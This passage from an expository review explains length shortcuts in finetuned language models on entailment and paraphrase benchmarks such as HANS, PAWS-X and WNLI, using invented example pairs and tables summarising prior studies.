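# Length shortcuts in finetuned language models on entailment and paraphrase benchmarks

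## What is a length shortcut?

A language model has a length shortcut when it uses the length of a text to answer a question about its meaning. If most long examples in its training data are labeled "false" and most short ones are labeled "true", the model can get most of them right by something like counting words. A high score is then no evidence that the model has processed the meaning at all. This matters in entailment and paraphrase tasks, where the model classifies how two texts relate.

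### Entailment and paraphrase

Entailment, or "natural language inference", is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", which follows from it. Swapping the judge and the actor in the premise gives "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words but does not imply the hypothesis.

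Some entailment datasets have three labels. For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), Bowman, Angeli and colleagues showed crowd workers a photograph's caption and asked for three new sentences: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the sample answers were "There are animals outdoors" (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (neutral) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (contradiction).

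Other datasets have only two labels, with neutral and contradiction merged into "non-entailment". McCoy and colleagues merged them because the two were often hard to tell apart. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, which points to neutral, but the sentence suggests that the actor didn't, which points to contradiction. Merging also changes how to interpret a score, because a system that always answers "non-entailment" is right 66% of the time on the corpus that Bowman and colleagues built.

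The paraphrase task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. In an example from *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights to Florida from NYC" are paraphrases. "Flights from Florida to New York" has exactly the same words as the first phrase but is not a paraphrase of it.

HANS and WNLI consist of entailment pairs, and PAWS-X consists of paraphrase pairs. All three benchmarks have two labels.

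### Finetuning and in-context learning

A pretrained language model has already learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. Finetuning and in-context learning are two common ways to get it to do a particular task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes finetuning as further training on labelled examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them. This training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged and puts solved examples in the prompt before the new question. GPT-3's prompt had room for about 10 to 100 examples. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares finetuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one.

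A shortcut learned in finetuning stays in the model's weights and affects every later input, while the examples in a prompt affect only the response to that prompt. Brown and colleagues listed the exploitation of spurious features among the disadvantages of finetuning, and argued that the risk grows as models become more expressive and training data narrower. They did not test this argument, since they did not finetune GPT-3. Schoch and Ji (2025) later compared finetuning and prompting on length biases in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*.

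### Ten training pairs and two rules

Here is an invented training set of ten entailment pairs. The label is "true" if the hypothesis follows from the premise and "false" if it doesn't.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Words in both | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dogs bark. | Dogs bark. | 5 | true |
| Ana sold her car. | Ana had a car. | 8 | true |
| The soup is boiling. | The soup is hot. | 8 | true |
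| Both windows broke. | A window broke. | 6 | true |
| Omar swam home. | Omar got wet. | 6 | true |
| The bakery on the corner closes early on Mondays because the owner teaches a class. | The bakery on the corner stays open late every Monday. | 25 | false |
| Lena told her brother that the last train to the coast had already left. | Lena and her brother travelled to the coast by train that night. | 26 | false |
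| The committee read all forty letters before it voted to keep the old library open. | The committee voted to close the old library without reading any letters. | 27 | false |
| Although the rain stopped at noon, the players waited until evening to start the match. | The players started the match in the morning while it was raining. | 27 | false |
| A nurse who had worked at the clinic for years trained the two new doctors. | The two new doctors trained a nurse who had just joined the clinic. | 28 | false |

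The intended rule, answering "true" if the hypothesis follows, labels all ten pairs correctly. So does answering "true" if the two texts together have fewer than 15 words. Finetuning adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on the training examples, and since neither rule makes any errors, nothing in the labels favours meaning over length.

More data of the same kind would not help. A new short pair with the label "true" suits both rules, and so does a new long pair with the label "false". A thousand of them would leave matters exactly where they were. What separates the rules is a pair that breaks the pattern:

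- **A short "false" pair.** Premise: "The soup is boiling." Hypothesis: "The soup is cold." The pair has eight words, so the length rule gives "true" and is wrong.
- **A long "true" pair.** Take the premise about the bakery with the hypothesis "On Mondays the bakery on the corner closes early." The pair has 24 words, so the length rule gives "false" and is wrong again.

If a share *p* of the test pairs follows the pattern (short and true, or long and false), the length rule scores *p*. A score of 90% would look respectable on a benchmark, while 50% is no better than a coin toss. On a reversed-length test, where every "true" pair is long and every "false" pair is short, the length rule scores zero and the meaning rule still scores 100%. A real model may give some weight to both length and meaning, in which case its score on the reversed-length test will lie between the two.

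### Why a test from the same source does not help

Machine learning researchers usually shuffle a dataset, train a model on most of it and test the model on the rest. This can show whether the model has merely memorised its training examples, but not whether it relies on a shortcut, because a pattern that runs through the whole dataset also appears in the test examples.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates shortcut learning with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple neural network classified new images with the same arrangement very well. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned to classify the objects by position. At least three rules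 would have passed the original test: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on more images of the same kind could not have shown which rule the network was using.

Something very similar happened with entailment. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, a large entailment dataset with text from many genres, and all four did well on MNLI's own test set. The researchers then tested them on HANS, in which every hypothesis uses words from its premise. When the hypothesis did not follow from the premise, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, while guessing would give 50%. In *On Length Divergence Bias in Textual Matching Models* (2021), Jiang, Lyu and colleagues studied length in paraphrase and search data. They likewise call test sets from the same source as the training data "overly lenient" on models that rely on superficial cues.

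A cruder check is to train a model on the hypotheses alone. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) trained a small model on the corpus of photo captions and got 89.4% accuracy. The same kind of model reached 61.6% when trained without the premises, where chance is 33.3%. Entailment can't be judged without a premise, so the 28 points above chance must come from other features of the hypotheses. Román Jaimes concludes that 61.6% is the proper baseline for the task. That is sensible, but the result doesn't prove that the model trained on both sentences relied on the same features.

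### Cues, spurious correlations and shortcuts

It helps to keep apart what is in the data and what a model does with it. A length cue is a property of data: any statistical link between the length of a text and its label. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, write down the general condition for a feature *a* and a label *y*:

$$P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$$

In words, the label is more or less likely among examples with the feature than among examples overall. Half of the ten pairs above are labeled "true", but every short pair is.

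Ravuru and Srivastava offer this as a definition of spurious correlation, but it is too broad on its own. The word "awful" in a film review also makes the label "negative" more likely, and that link is not an accident of the dataset. They make a similar point about sentiment words, which correlate with the label because they are what the task measures. A correlation should therefore count as spurious only if it holds in the training data but is not part of the task. Researchers disagree about which correlations are part of the task, and Eisenstein (2022) argues in *Informativeness and Invariance* that deciding this takes knowledge of the subject as well as statistics.

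Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that work well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. A model takes a length shortcut when it uses a length cue instead of the meaning of the sentences.

A cue can strongly predict a label without any model relying on it. In MNLI, Ravuru and Srivastava found that when the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no", the odds of the label associated with this pattern are about ten times as high as without it. Neither of the two models they trained, BERT and RoBERTa, relied on the pattern. They tested this by having another language model edit the sentences to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer, then checking whether the classifier's probability for that label dropped.

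The same idea applies to length: one can make a text longer without changing what follows from it, and check whether the answer changes. But Ravuru and Srivastava concede that an edit cannot hold everything else in the text fixed. This is a serious problem for length, because the only way to lengthen a sentence is to add words, and those words may also be cues.

### Four things that go by the name of length

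Papers on this subject use "length" to mean at least four different quantities, and a dataset can have a cue in one but not another.

**Input length** is the number of words or tokens (the word pieces that a model processes) in the full input for one example. Schoch and Ji measure it with one standard word-splitting tool instead of each model's own, so an example has the same length for every model. Their count includes the fixed wording of the prompt, which is the same throughout a dataset and so gives no information about the label.

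**Hypothesis length** is the length of the hypothesis alone, without the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) showed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that neutral hypotheses tend to be longer than entailed ones in SNLI, a corpus whose premises are photo captions.

**Length divergence** compares the two texts with each other. Jiang and colleagues take the difference between their word counts and divide it by the smaller count:

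$$\frac{|L_1 - L_2|}{\min(L_1, L_2)}$$

One of their examples is a pair of news sentences with 10 and 22 words, a length divergence of 12/10, or 1.2. The model classified them as non-paraphrases, although they are paraphrases. It also wrongly labeled as paraphrases a pair with 15 and 19 words, a divergence of about 0.27. These two errors illustrate the fault but are weak evidence for it. Earlier work did not always treat comparing lengths as a problem. Bowman and colleagues openly gave one of their classifiers the difference in length between premise and hypothesis as a feature.

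**The length of a candidate answer** can be a shortcut when the model has to choose between answers or grade them. Schoch and Ji mention a task of picking the right ending for a short story, in which always choosing the longer ending beats chance. Ravuru and Srivastava found length patterns in RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers for testing models that score other models' output.

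Two pairs can have the same input length but different divergences. A premise of 20 words with a hypothesis of 5 has an input length of 25 and a divergence of 3. A premise of 13 words with a hypothesis of 12 also has an input length of 25, but its divergence is about 0.08. In the ten invented pairs, input length and hypothesis length each separate "true" from "false" perfectly, but divergence does not, because it is 0.5 for both the barking dogs and the bakery.

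This may explain part of an apparent disagreement. Baillargeon and Lamontagne (2022) study the length of the whole input in *Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks*. They write that most public datasets do not have the problem, and they worry more about private medical and insurance datasets. Jiang and colleagues measured length divergence instead, and found a cue in all four of the public datasets they examined.

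Schoch and Ji's prompts for HANS, PAWS-X and WNLI end by asking "True or False?" or whether both sentences mean the same thing. The answer is a single word, so the length of a candidate answer can't be a cue, and only the other three quantities can. PAWS-X has no hypothesis, since neither sentence of a paraphrase pair is the premise of the other. The nearest equivalent to hypothesis length is the length of the second sentence.

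## Do ordinary datasets give the label away through length, and do models use it?

In ordinary datasets, length often predicts the label, but usually only weakly, and the direction varies between datasets. It is harder to tell whether models use this cue. Several tests have found effects that look like a length shortcut, but most have other plausible explanations.

### How neutral hypotheses come to be longer

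In SNLI, whose premises are photo captions, the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues found that half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailed. If length were unrelated to the label, each share would be about a third.

The writing task probably produced this pattern. Crowd workers had to write a true, a possible and a false sentence for each caption, and an easy way to write a true one is to copy the caption and leave out some words. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradicting ones. A neutral sentence must include something the caption neither confirms nor rules out, which often means adding words. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote that she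 was doing it "to help provide for her family". The instructions may have encouraged workers to add a purpose, since the sample neutral sentence also had one, "to catch a stick".

Trokhymovych and Saez-Trumper (2021) compared the lengths again in *WikiCheck*, a paper on automatic fact-checking, and found that premises are equally long under every label. This is expected, because workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind for every caption. The length cue therefore comes entirely from the hypothesis, and the length of the full input is a noisier version of it. Both teams found a weaker cue in MultiNLI (also called MNLI), where neutral hypotheses still tend to be longer. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that the dataset's variety of genres may have weakened the cue.

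Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove such habits. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral nearly the same instructions as the SNLI workers. A BERT model finetuned on their hypotheses, without the premises, classified 86% to 96% of them correctly, compared with 72% for the human-written ones. Of GPT-4's hypotheses containing the word "to", 85% were neutral, as were 89% of those containing "for". Both words often introduce a purpose, so GPT-4 may well have lengthened its neutral sentences the same way people did, though this is a guess based on vocabulary rather than measured length.

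### Datasets with a weak, absent or reversed cue

MedNLI is a medical entailment dataset. Physicians wrote its hypotheses from hospital notes, and they too had to write one for each label. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, found a median length of 5 tokens for all three labels, so writing one hypothesis per label doesn't always produce a length cue. Perhaps the physicians' sentences were too short for trimming or padding to make much difference.

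MedNLI's labels can still be predicted from other cues. A simple classifier given only the hypotheses was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. One reason is that physicians often contradicted a note about a seriously ill patient by writing that something was normal. Of the pairs that fit this pattern, 83.8% were contradictions. A high score from hypotheses alone is therefore not evidence of a length cue.

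Neutral hypotheses are the longest in two Chinese datasets, as they are in SNLI. Chen and Zhou (2025), in *Quality over Quantity*, report a difference of a token or two in both CMNLI, which consists largely of translated English pairs, and OCNLI, which uses original Chinese text. They suggest that a neutral statement needs more modifiers, such as "possibly" or "under certain conditions".

| Mean hypothesis length, in tokens | Entailed | Neutral | Contradicting |
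|---|---|---|---|
| MedNLI | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| OCNLI | 10.7 | 11.9 | 11.0 |
| CMNLI | 17.1 | 18.3 | 16.1 |

Hypothesis length seems to be a poor feature for predicting the label, judging by Chen and Zhou's own counts, although they call it an effective one. They divide the hypotheses into five or six length intervals and give each label's share in every interval. For example, 22.5% of contradicting hypotheses in CMNLI have at most 10 tokens, compared with 12.9% of neutral ones. A rule that always picks the most common label in each interval would be right on about 38% of CMNLI and 37% of OCNLI, whereas giving the same answer every time scores 33% and 34%. Finer intervals might make the rule slightly more accurate. A model that learned only this rule would be almost useless, but one that also used the meaning of the sentences could still use length to decide doubtful cases.

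The length pattern is reversed in *SEA-NLI* (Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian culture. GPT-5.2 wrote an entailed, a neutral and a contradicting hypothesis for each premise. The entailed ones came out longest and the neutral ones shortest. The prompt prohibited differences of more than four words between hypotheses for the same premise, which makes the differences smaller but doesn't stop one label from usually being the longest.

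The researchers then scored a rule that uses only length, labeling the longest hypothesis "entailment", the middle one "contradiction" and the shortest "neutral". They used the weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each label and then averages the results, weighting each label by its frequency.

| Part of the data | Score of the length-only rule |
|---|---|
| Before filtering | 51.02 |
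| Normal set | 39.02 |
| Hard set | 54.04 |

In the normal set, every premise has one hypothesis of each kind, so a random ranking would score about 33. The rule scores 39, so some of the cue survived the filtering, which removed pairs that two other classifiers had labeled correctly. Entailment is overrepresented in the hard set, and Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute the score of 54 there to this imbalance. Measuring how much length contributes to that score would also require the score of a rule that always answers "entailment".

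The rule also has an advantage over an ordinary classifier because it compares several hypotheses for the same premise. A classifier normally receives one pair at a time, so it can't determine whether a 14-word hypothesis is the longest of its group. The scores of 51 and 39 therefore probably overstate what a model could gain from length in practice.

### Do entailment models rely on the hypothesis?

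Gururangan and colleagues tested whether full entailment models benefit from cues in the hypothesis. They trained a simple classifier on hypotheses alone, and it got 67% of SNLI right. They called the test examples it classified correctly "easy" and the rest "hard". They then trained three stronger models on both the premise and the hypothesis. One of them, ESIM, scored 92.6% on the easy examples and 71.3% on the hard ones, and the other two showed similar gaps.

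The gap suggests that the models used the same cues as the simple classifier, fastText, but those cues need not include length. Because fastText represents a sentence by averaging the vectors of its words and word pairs, it has no direct measure of sentence length. Some of the hard examples may also be hard for reasons unrelated to cues.

Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, tested three models finetuned on MultiNLI after removing the premises from the test inputs. RoBERTa, XLNet and BERT all scored between 35% and 36%, about the same as always giving the most common label. If the models chose labels by hypothesis length alone, they should have done better, because they still had the hypotheses. But an input without a premise is unlike anything in their training data, so a model might give one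 fixed answer to all such inputs while still using length on normal ones.

### Length divergence in paraphrase data

Jiang and colleagues ran the most direct test on paraphrase data. They used length divergence, the relative difference in length between the two texts in a pair.

One of their datasets was QQP, a collection of question pairs from Quora labeled by whether the two questions mean the same thing. They sorted its 40,430 test pairs by divergence and split them into four roughly equal groups. The share of paraphrases was 0.41 in the least divergent group and 0.24 in the most divergent, but it was highest in the second group.

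To make length uninformative, they randomly deleted pairs until paraphrases made up 37% of every group, the same share as in the full test set.

| Length divergence | Pairs | Share of paraphrases | Pairs deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 9,836 | 0.41 | 670 paraphrases |
| Second | 8,890 | 0.45 | 1,085 paraphrases |
| Third | 11,133 | 0.38 | 267 paraphrases |
| Highest | 10,571 | 0.24 | 3,578 non-paraphrases |

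Jiang and colleagues go too far in writing that models using the heuristic are "guaranteed to fail" on the remaining 34,830 pairs, which they call an adversarial test set. Length doesn't predict the label in this set, rather than predicting the wrong label as it would in a reversed-length test.

Length alone could not have raised accuracy much on the original test either. Non-paraphrases are the majority in all four groups, so the best guess from the group alone is always "not a paraphrase". This guess is right 63% of the time, the same as without knowing the length. Length can help a model only when the words leave it uncertain.

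All four models did slightly worse on the adversarial set. BERT's accuracy fell from 83.51% to 82.57%, and the other three lost between 0.6 and 1.5 points. This BERT was a very small version with two layers and about 4.4 million parameters, so the result may not hold for larger models.

Some drops on other datasets were much larger. On Microblog, a dataset for finding tweets that match a search query, BERT's mean average precision fell from 47.11 to 38.15. This measure is higher when relevant results rank nearer the top. But ESIM's score on the same data rose from 14.54 to 17.84, and BERT's rose from 87.22 to 89.61 on TrecQA, a question-answering dataset. Across all models, datasets and measures, 5 of the 28 scores rose. For these two search datasets, the researchers had deleted the most divergent quarter instead of balancing the labels within each group. This could easily make the test harder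 or easier for reasons unrelated to a length shortcut.

### Were the deleted pairs simply easier?

The drop on QQP is weaker evidence that models use length than it looks. The adversarial set is the original set with 5,600 pairs deleted, and the models had the same weights in both tests, so they gave the same answers to the remaining 34,830 pairs. Their scores fell only because they had done better on the deleted pairs than on the rest.

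BERT's accuracy on the deleted pairs was about 89%, calculated from the published figures. It was right on about 33,760 of the original pairs and 28,760 of the remaining ones, so it got about 5,000 of the 5,600 deleted pairs right.

A length shortcut would explain this, but the deleted pairs may also have been easy for a model that compared only meanings. Most of them were non-paraphrases with very different lengths, which a model using the shortcut would tend to get right. But a six-word question and a twenty-word question are often about plainly different things, or the long one adds conditions that the short one lacks. For example, "How do I learn Python?" is not the same question as "How do I learn Python in a month if I already know Java and can't pay for a course?" The deleted paraphrases, which mostly had similar lengths, may likewise have been easy because their wording was nearly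 identical.

A second result avoids part of this problem. Within the adversarial set, Jiang and colleagues measured recall, the share of true paraphrases that a model recognises. For the models they tested, recall fell from the group with the smallest length differences to the group with the largest. All four groups had the same share of paraphrases, so the decline can't be explained by differences in label frequency like those in the test set. The models rejected true paraphrases more often when the two questions differed more in length, as we would expect if they used a length shortcut.

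Even so, paraphrases of very different lengths may just be harder to recognise, because the longer question contains words with no counterpart in the shorter one. Jiang and colleagues also showed that a simple classifier could predict text length from the internal representations of three of the models, but a model may represent length without using it to choose a label. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, researchers would have to change a text's length without changing its meaning or difficulty.

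### Adding text that says nothing

*Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) comes close to doing this. The researchers added "and true is true" five times to the end of every premise in MultiNLI's development set, making each premise 20 words longer. Since "true is true" always holds, adding it doesn't change what follows from the premise, so the correct label stays the same. They called this the "length mismatch" test because they thought long premises might distract models. In an earlier analysis of one model's mistakes, they had attributed only 3% to this cause and 29% to misleading word overlap.

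All six models did worse on the altered pairs, losing between 10 and 26 percentage points. The model that scored highest on the normal data fell from 74.2% to 48.2%. Human annotators did much better, agreeing with the original label 85% of the time on a sample of the altered pairs, which is close to normal for this kind of data.

At first sight, this looks like a strong length effect. Wrong "neutral" answers also made up a larger share of each model's errors, as they would if the model had learned to associate longer inputs with "neutral". For a simple baseline model, this share rose from 38.5% to 75.9%.

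Naik and colleagues give a different, more convincing explanation. The added words don't appear in the hypothesis, so they reduce the proportion of words the two sentences share. Models treat overlap as a sign of entailment, and when it is low they default to "neutral". The training data also gave the models little basis for using premise length, since premises in MultiNLI are about equally long under every label. A fair test of the length cue in the data would lengthen the hypothesis instead.

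Their "word overlap" test did lengthen the hypothesis, by adding "and true is true" to it once. Accuracy fell again, to between 47% and 58%, and most models again gave too many "neutral" answers. But this test changes overlap and length together, so it can't separate their effects either.

Aspillaga and colleagues separated them better by varying the number of repetitions. They used the same three models as in the test without premises, all of which are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. Longer premises lowered accuracy only slightly, from 90.0% to 87.5% for RoBERTa, from 89.2% to 87.2% for XLNet, and from 86.0% to 83.7% for BERT. Changes to the hypothesis had a much larger effect. Adding the phrase once lowered XLNet's accuracy by nearly 20 points, but with more repetitions, up to five, its accuracy rose almost back to normal. The other two models behaved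 similarly.

If a simple length shortcut pushed models towards "neutral" on longer hypotheses, five repetitions of the phrase should do more damage than one, but they did less. The errors don't fit this explanation well either, since BERT and XLNet mostly labelled entailed pairs as neutral when they erred, while RoBERTa mostly labelled neutral pairs as entailed. The phrase itself seems to have caused the errors, and with enough repetitions the models may have treated it as irrelevant.

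These results make it unlikely that the models were just counting words, but they don't rule out a subtler use of length. The padding "and true is true" looks nothing like the purposes and adjectives that crowd workers added to their neutral hypotheses, so a model that can ignore it might still be influenced by the length of a natural sentence that is longer than usual.

### Evidence from newer models

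Most of the models described so far are small and old. Work on more recent ones bears on the question less directly.

In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran Naik and colleagues' stress tests on five prompted models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. With eight solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 71.9% on SNLI and 62.1% on the stress tests. The stress-test score pools the long premises with added negations, spelling errors and reduced word overlap, so it doesn't isolate the effect of length. Some of the gap could also be due to the prompt examples coming from SNLI, while the stress tests use MultiNLI sentences.

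In one fake news dataset used in *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), fake articles tended to be longer than real ones. Cutting all the articles to 50 words removed most of this difference but lowered the F1 score only from 0.929 to 0.922. The paper concludes that the length cue inflates performance only marginally. The small drop shows that a classifier can do the task almost as well without the cue. It doesn't show that the classifier ignored length when the full articles were available. If either length or wording is enough to do the task, removing one changes the score little, whichever the classifier was using before.

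Some studies of length measure whether longer inputs are harder for models. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, found that models with more than 90% overall accuracy did not do systematically worse on arguments with more than three premises. This suggests that strong models can handle longer arguments, but they could still have a length shortcut. A test would reveal the shortcut only if length had been linked to the answer in training and the test broke that link.

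In SNLI, neutral hypotheses tend to be the longest, while in SEA-NLI they tend to be the shortest, so a length shortcut learned from SNLI would mislead a model on SEA-NLI. Chomphooyod and colleagues finetuned three smaller models on SNLI and XNLI, a multilingual dataset translated from English. These models scored between 69 and 71 on the English version of SEA-NLI's normal set, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers only prompted, scored 89 and 90.

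A length shortcut may have contributed to that gap, but there are at least two other good explanations. The larger models probably know much more about Southeast Asia. The researchers also chose the pairs in the normal set partly because DeBERTa-v3, another model finetuned for entailment, got them wrong, so similar models were likely to struggle with them whatever the length of the hypotheses.

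## What do HANS, PAWS-X and WNLI test?

These benchmarks test whether a model can judge meaning when an easier cue doesn't help. In HANS and PAWS-X, the cue is lexical overlap, the share of words the two texts have in common. In WNLI, it is any link between particular words and the answer. None of the three was designed to detect whether a model relies on length.

| | Task | Training pairs | Validation pairs | Intended to defeat |
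|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | Entailment | 30,000 | 30,000 | Lexical overlap and two narrower rules |
| PAWS-X (English part) | Paraphrase | 49,401 | 2,000 | Lexical overlap |
| WNLI | Entailment | 635 | 71 | Word statistics |

### HANS: sentences made from templates

McCoy and colleagues suspected that entailment models follow three faulty rules. Each rule is right for some pairs and wrong for others.

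| Rule: a premise entails... | A pair where the rule is right | A pair where the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words (lexical overlap) | "The lawyer was advised by the actor." / "The actor advised the lawyer." | "The doctors visited the lawyer." / "The lawyer visited the doctors." |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer." / "Tourists helped the lawyer." | "The senator near the lawyer danced." / "The lawyer danced." |
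| any complete grammatical unit in it (constituent) | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran." / "The actor slept." | "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist." / "The actor slept." |

For each rule, HANS has five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. Each template is filled with different words to make 1,000 pairs, or 30,000 in all. A model that follows the rules answers "entailment" every time and gets exactly half of the pairs right.

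HANS also uses a vocabulary in which nearly any noun can go with any verb. Otherwise a model could reject a hypothesis like "The book read the student" as absurd without looking at the premise.

The 30,000 training pairs are new sentences from the same templates. When McCoy and colleagues added them to the MNLI training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to about 100%. Some of this gain came from learning the templates. When they left out certain templates, including the one where a passive premise entails an active hypothesis, BERT got 0% on pairs from that one. The training data still had passive premises labeled "non-entailment", so BERT had probably learned to give that label to any pair with a passive premise.

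Templates also affect length, because each one fixes almost every word except the nouns and verbs. Pairs that swap subject and object, as in the example with the doctors and the lawyer, always have 10 words. The premise "Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors helped the bankers" and the hypothesis "The doctors helped the bankers" have 16 words together. Selecting the shortest or longest HANS pairs therefore also selects certain sentence patterns, and a model could learn those instead of the length.

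### PAWS-X: the same words in a different order

The English pairs in PAWS-X come unchanged from PAWS, a paraphrase dataset that Zhang and colleagues built, and their sentences were taken or adapted from Wikipedia. *PAWS-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) added human translations of 4,000 PAWS pairs into six other languages. One English pair is "However, in order to defeat Slovak, Derek must become a vampire attacker" and "However, in order to become Slovak, Derek must defeat a vampire assassin". The two sentences share almost all their words but don't mean the same thing.

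Zhang and colleagues made such pairs in three steps:

1. A program swapped words or phrases of the same type within a sentence, such as two names or two adjectives, and kept the result if a language model found it natural enough. On Wikipedia sentences, 88% of these swaps changed the meaning.
2. A translation system turned sentences into German and back into English. This changed some of the wording or word order but usually kept the meaning, so 95% of these pairs were paraphrases.
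3. To balance the labels, the researchers also paired the swapped version of a sentence with its back-translated version. If exactly one of the two had kept the original meaning, the new pair was a non-paraphrase.

In the third step, five people judged each pair from the first two steps, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least four agreed. The final Wikipedia set is 44% paraphrases. Without this step, a model could have done well by detecting which method had produced a pair.

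### WNLI: pronoun puzzles

WNLI is one of nine tasks in a benchmark that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, put together. Its source is the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. Experts wrote the puzzles by hand so that the answer depends on a single word or phrase. To turn them into entailment pairs, Wang and colleagues replaced the pronoun with each possible referent and asked whether the result follows from the original. Here is an invented example:

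| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Marta insulted Lily because she was angry. | Marta was angry. | true |
| Marta insulted Lily because she was angry. | Lily was angry. | false |
| Marta soothed Lily because she was angry. | Marta was angry. | false |
| Marta soothed Lily because she was angry. | Lily was angry. | true |

Each hypothesis is true in one pair and false in another, so the hypothesis alone doesn't help predict the label. Overlap doesn't help either, because it is the same in all four pairs.

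Because of this design, splitting the pairs into training and validation sets unintentionally put some hypotheses in both, with opposite labels. If the first pair above is in the training set and the third is in the validation set, a model that has memorized "Marta was angry" as true will get the third pair wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore call the validation set adversarial.

They trained six models on all nine tasks together, and these scored between 9.9% and 32.4% on the WNLI validation set. Two of the models got the lowest score, 7 right out of 71, while guessing would get about 35. A model that scores this far below chance must have learned something that gives the wrong answer, and memorized hypotheses are the likely cause. The same kinds of model scored 55% to 61% when trained on WNLI alone. Three of the six got exactly 40 out of 71, which suggests that those three gave the same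 answer to every pair.

This makes length shortcuts harder to study with WNLI. Two pairs that share a hypothesis usually differ by only a word or so in the premise, so they are about equally long. Suppose the training examples are short "true" pairs and long "false" pairs. A model that memorizes the hypotheses and their labels will then answer "true" to short validation pairs labeled "false", and "false" to long ones labeled "true". A model with a length shortcut makes the same mistakes, so poor accuracy on pairs that break the length pattern is weaker evidence of a length shortcut on WNLI than on the other two datasets.

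The official test set has 146 pairs, of which 65% are non-entailment. Always giving that answer scores 65.1%, and no model in the GLUE paper beat that score. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, reported that no system on the public leaderboard had beaten it either, and that several papers excused their results by calling the task broken. Nangia and Bowman disagreed, because people scored higher on WNLI than on most other GLUE tasks. They thought neural models of the time were bad at learning from a small training set with no easy cues.

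### How long are "true" and "false" pairs?

Schoch and Ji measured the average input length for each label in the validation sets, and their other figures show the longest and shortest training pairs. All lengths below are in tokens and include the fixed words of the prompt. For PAWS-X, "true" means the sentences are paraphrases.

| | Average, "true" | Average, "false" | Range in training, "true" | Range in training, "false" |
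|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 20.53 | 20.99 | 13–27 | 15–27 |
| PAWS-X | 58.63 | 58.63 | 26–86 | 26–85 |
| WNLI | 40.23 | 37.00 | 19–93 | 19–92 |

In HANS and PAWS-X, the average input length is nearly the same for both labels, so it gives almost no cue to the correct one. The ranges are also nearly the same, which means that neither label has all the very short and very long pairs. The main exception is that the shortest "true" pairs in HANS are two tokens shorter than the shortest "false" ones.

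This balance is a by-product of blocking other shortcuts. In PAWS-X, paraphrases and non-paraphrases come from the same sentences with a few words moved or replaced. In HANS, both labels have short and long templates.

In WNLI, "true" pairs average about three tokens longer than "false" pairs, a small cue that is probably an accident of the split. Each puzzle yields a "true" and a "false" pair with the same premise, so the difference would almost vanish if both were always in the same set. With only 71 pairs of widely varying length, a three-token gap could easily arise by chance.

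Judging by the published templates, a HANS pair has zero length divergence only when one sentence swaps the other's subject and object, and those pairs are always labelled "false". Equal length is therefore a perfect cue to the label, but only for 1,000 of the 30,000 pairs. In PAWS, about 8% of pairs consist of two identical sentences, because annotators sometimes corrected a swapped sentence back to the original. Zhang and colleagues left these pairs in the training set and removed them from the test sets.

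Finetuning on a random sample of HANS or PAWS-X therefore gives a model very little basis for associating input length with either label. If a finetuned model depends strongly on length, the cause must be mainly the selection of its training examples. The balance also makes the validation sets useful for detecting this dependence, since they already contain short and long pairs with both labels, and a model that used only length would score about 50%.

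### Progress on lexical overlap since 2019

Doing well on HANS or PAWS shows that a model doesn't depend on word overlap, but it could still depend on length. The history of the overlap shortcut is still useful because it shows what makes a finetuned model pick up or drop a shortcut.

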